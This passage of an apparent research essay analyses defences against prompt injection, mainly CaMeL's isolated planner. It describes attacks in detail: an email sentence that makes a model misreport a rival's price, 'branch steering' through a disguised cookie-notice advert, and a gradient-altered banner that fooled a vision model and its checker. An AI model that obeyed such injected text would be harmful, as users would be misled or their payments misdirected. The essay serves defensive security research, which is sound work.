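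A supplier could put most of those lies directly into the email, so a summary of one email adds only the assistant's apparent endorsement. An injection can do more when the quarantined model receives several emails together. If the user asks for a comparison of three suppliers' quotes, a sentence in one email could make the model misreport a competitor's price, which the supplier could not change by lying in its own email. A developer can prevent this by running the quarantined model on each email separately, as RobustRAG does with retrieved passages, but another component then has to combine the results.

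False values can also affect which actions the system takes. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice if the supplier's email confirms delivery. The amount and the account come from the user, so their tags are clean, but the supplier's email determines whether the payment goes out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that tags that track data but ignore such conditions aren't sufficient for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode, intended to close this gap, that also tags whatever depends on a condition.

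Foerster and colleagues call attacks of this type branch steering and demonstrated two on their screen-operating agents. In the first, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step to find and dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. In the second, they used gradients to alter the pixels of an advertising banner until the quarantined vision model returned coordinates and reasoning that seemed to fit what the plan had asked it to find, because the banner's own coordinates would have given the attack away. A second model that checked the answer against the screenshot didn't catch this attack, even at a setting that raised many false alarms.

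The second attack is an adversarial example of the kind that fools image classifiers, and it worked even though the system's planner was completely isolated. Isolating the planner limited what the attacker could achieve, because the agent could take only steps in the plan, but it did not make the vision model less fragile.

### What follows about the cause

CaMeL's planner is an ordinary language model that processes instructions and data with the same vocabulary, embeddings and computation, and nobody retrained it to resist injections. Keeping the email out of its input is enough to stop the email from adding actions. In the multi-agent experiment, hijackings return when untrusted text gets back into the input. This is strong evidence that an injection works only if the attacker's text can influence the choice of action.

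CaMeL is much weaker evidence that sharing a channel is what makes trained precedence brittle. Testing for a root cause would require removing the sharing while the model keeps using outside text. CaMeL's planner doesn't use the email. The quarantined model does, but there the request and the email still share a stream, and the email can still take over the answer. CaMeL moves the brittle judgment to the quarantined model, where a mistake can do less damage.

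The inseparability theorem likewise applies to only part of CaMeL. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls, as CaMeL's interpreter does. The exemption doesn't cover the quarantined model's answer, because that comes from a shared pipeline. Bhattarai and Vu argue for enforcement outside the model, but they also concede that it can't prevent harmful content in an action the user is allowed to take. David C cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design, which fits the advice to treat a model as a deputy that will sometimes be confused.

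The fragility of neural networks is the better-supported explanation of why adversarial searches succeed when untrusted text can still influence the model. It accounts for jailbreak suffixes, the altered banner, and the result with gated attention heads, where an unforgeable label made the search take about three times as much effort but didn't stop it. It doesn't account for the fluent attacks, in which a model gives too much weight to style. Late exposure to role labels could explain those, and tests on models that learned their labels in fine-tuning can't rule this out.

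The shared channel can therefore fairly be called the root cause when the harm is an unauthorised action, because developers can close the route from the email to the action and the harm stops. They can't close the route from the email to its summary, since a summary that didn't depend on the email would be useless. Protecting the summary still depends on how well the model has learned to treat the supplier's sentence as something to report.
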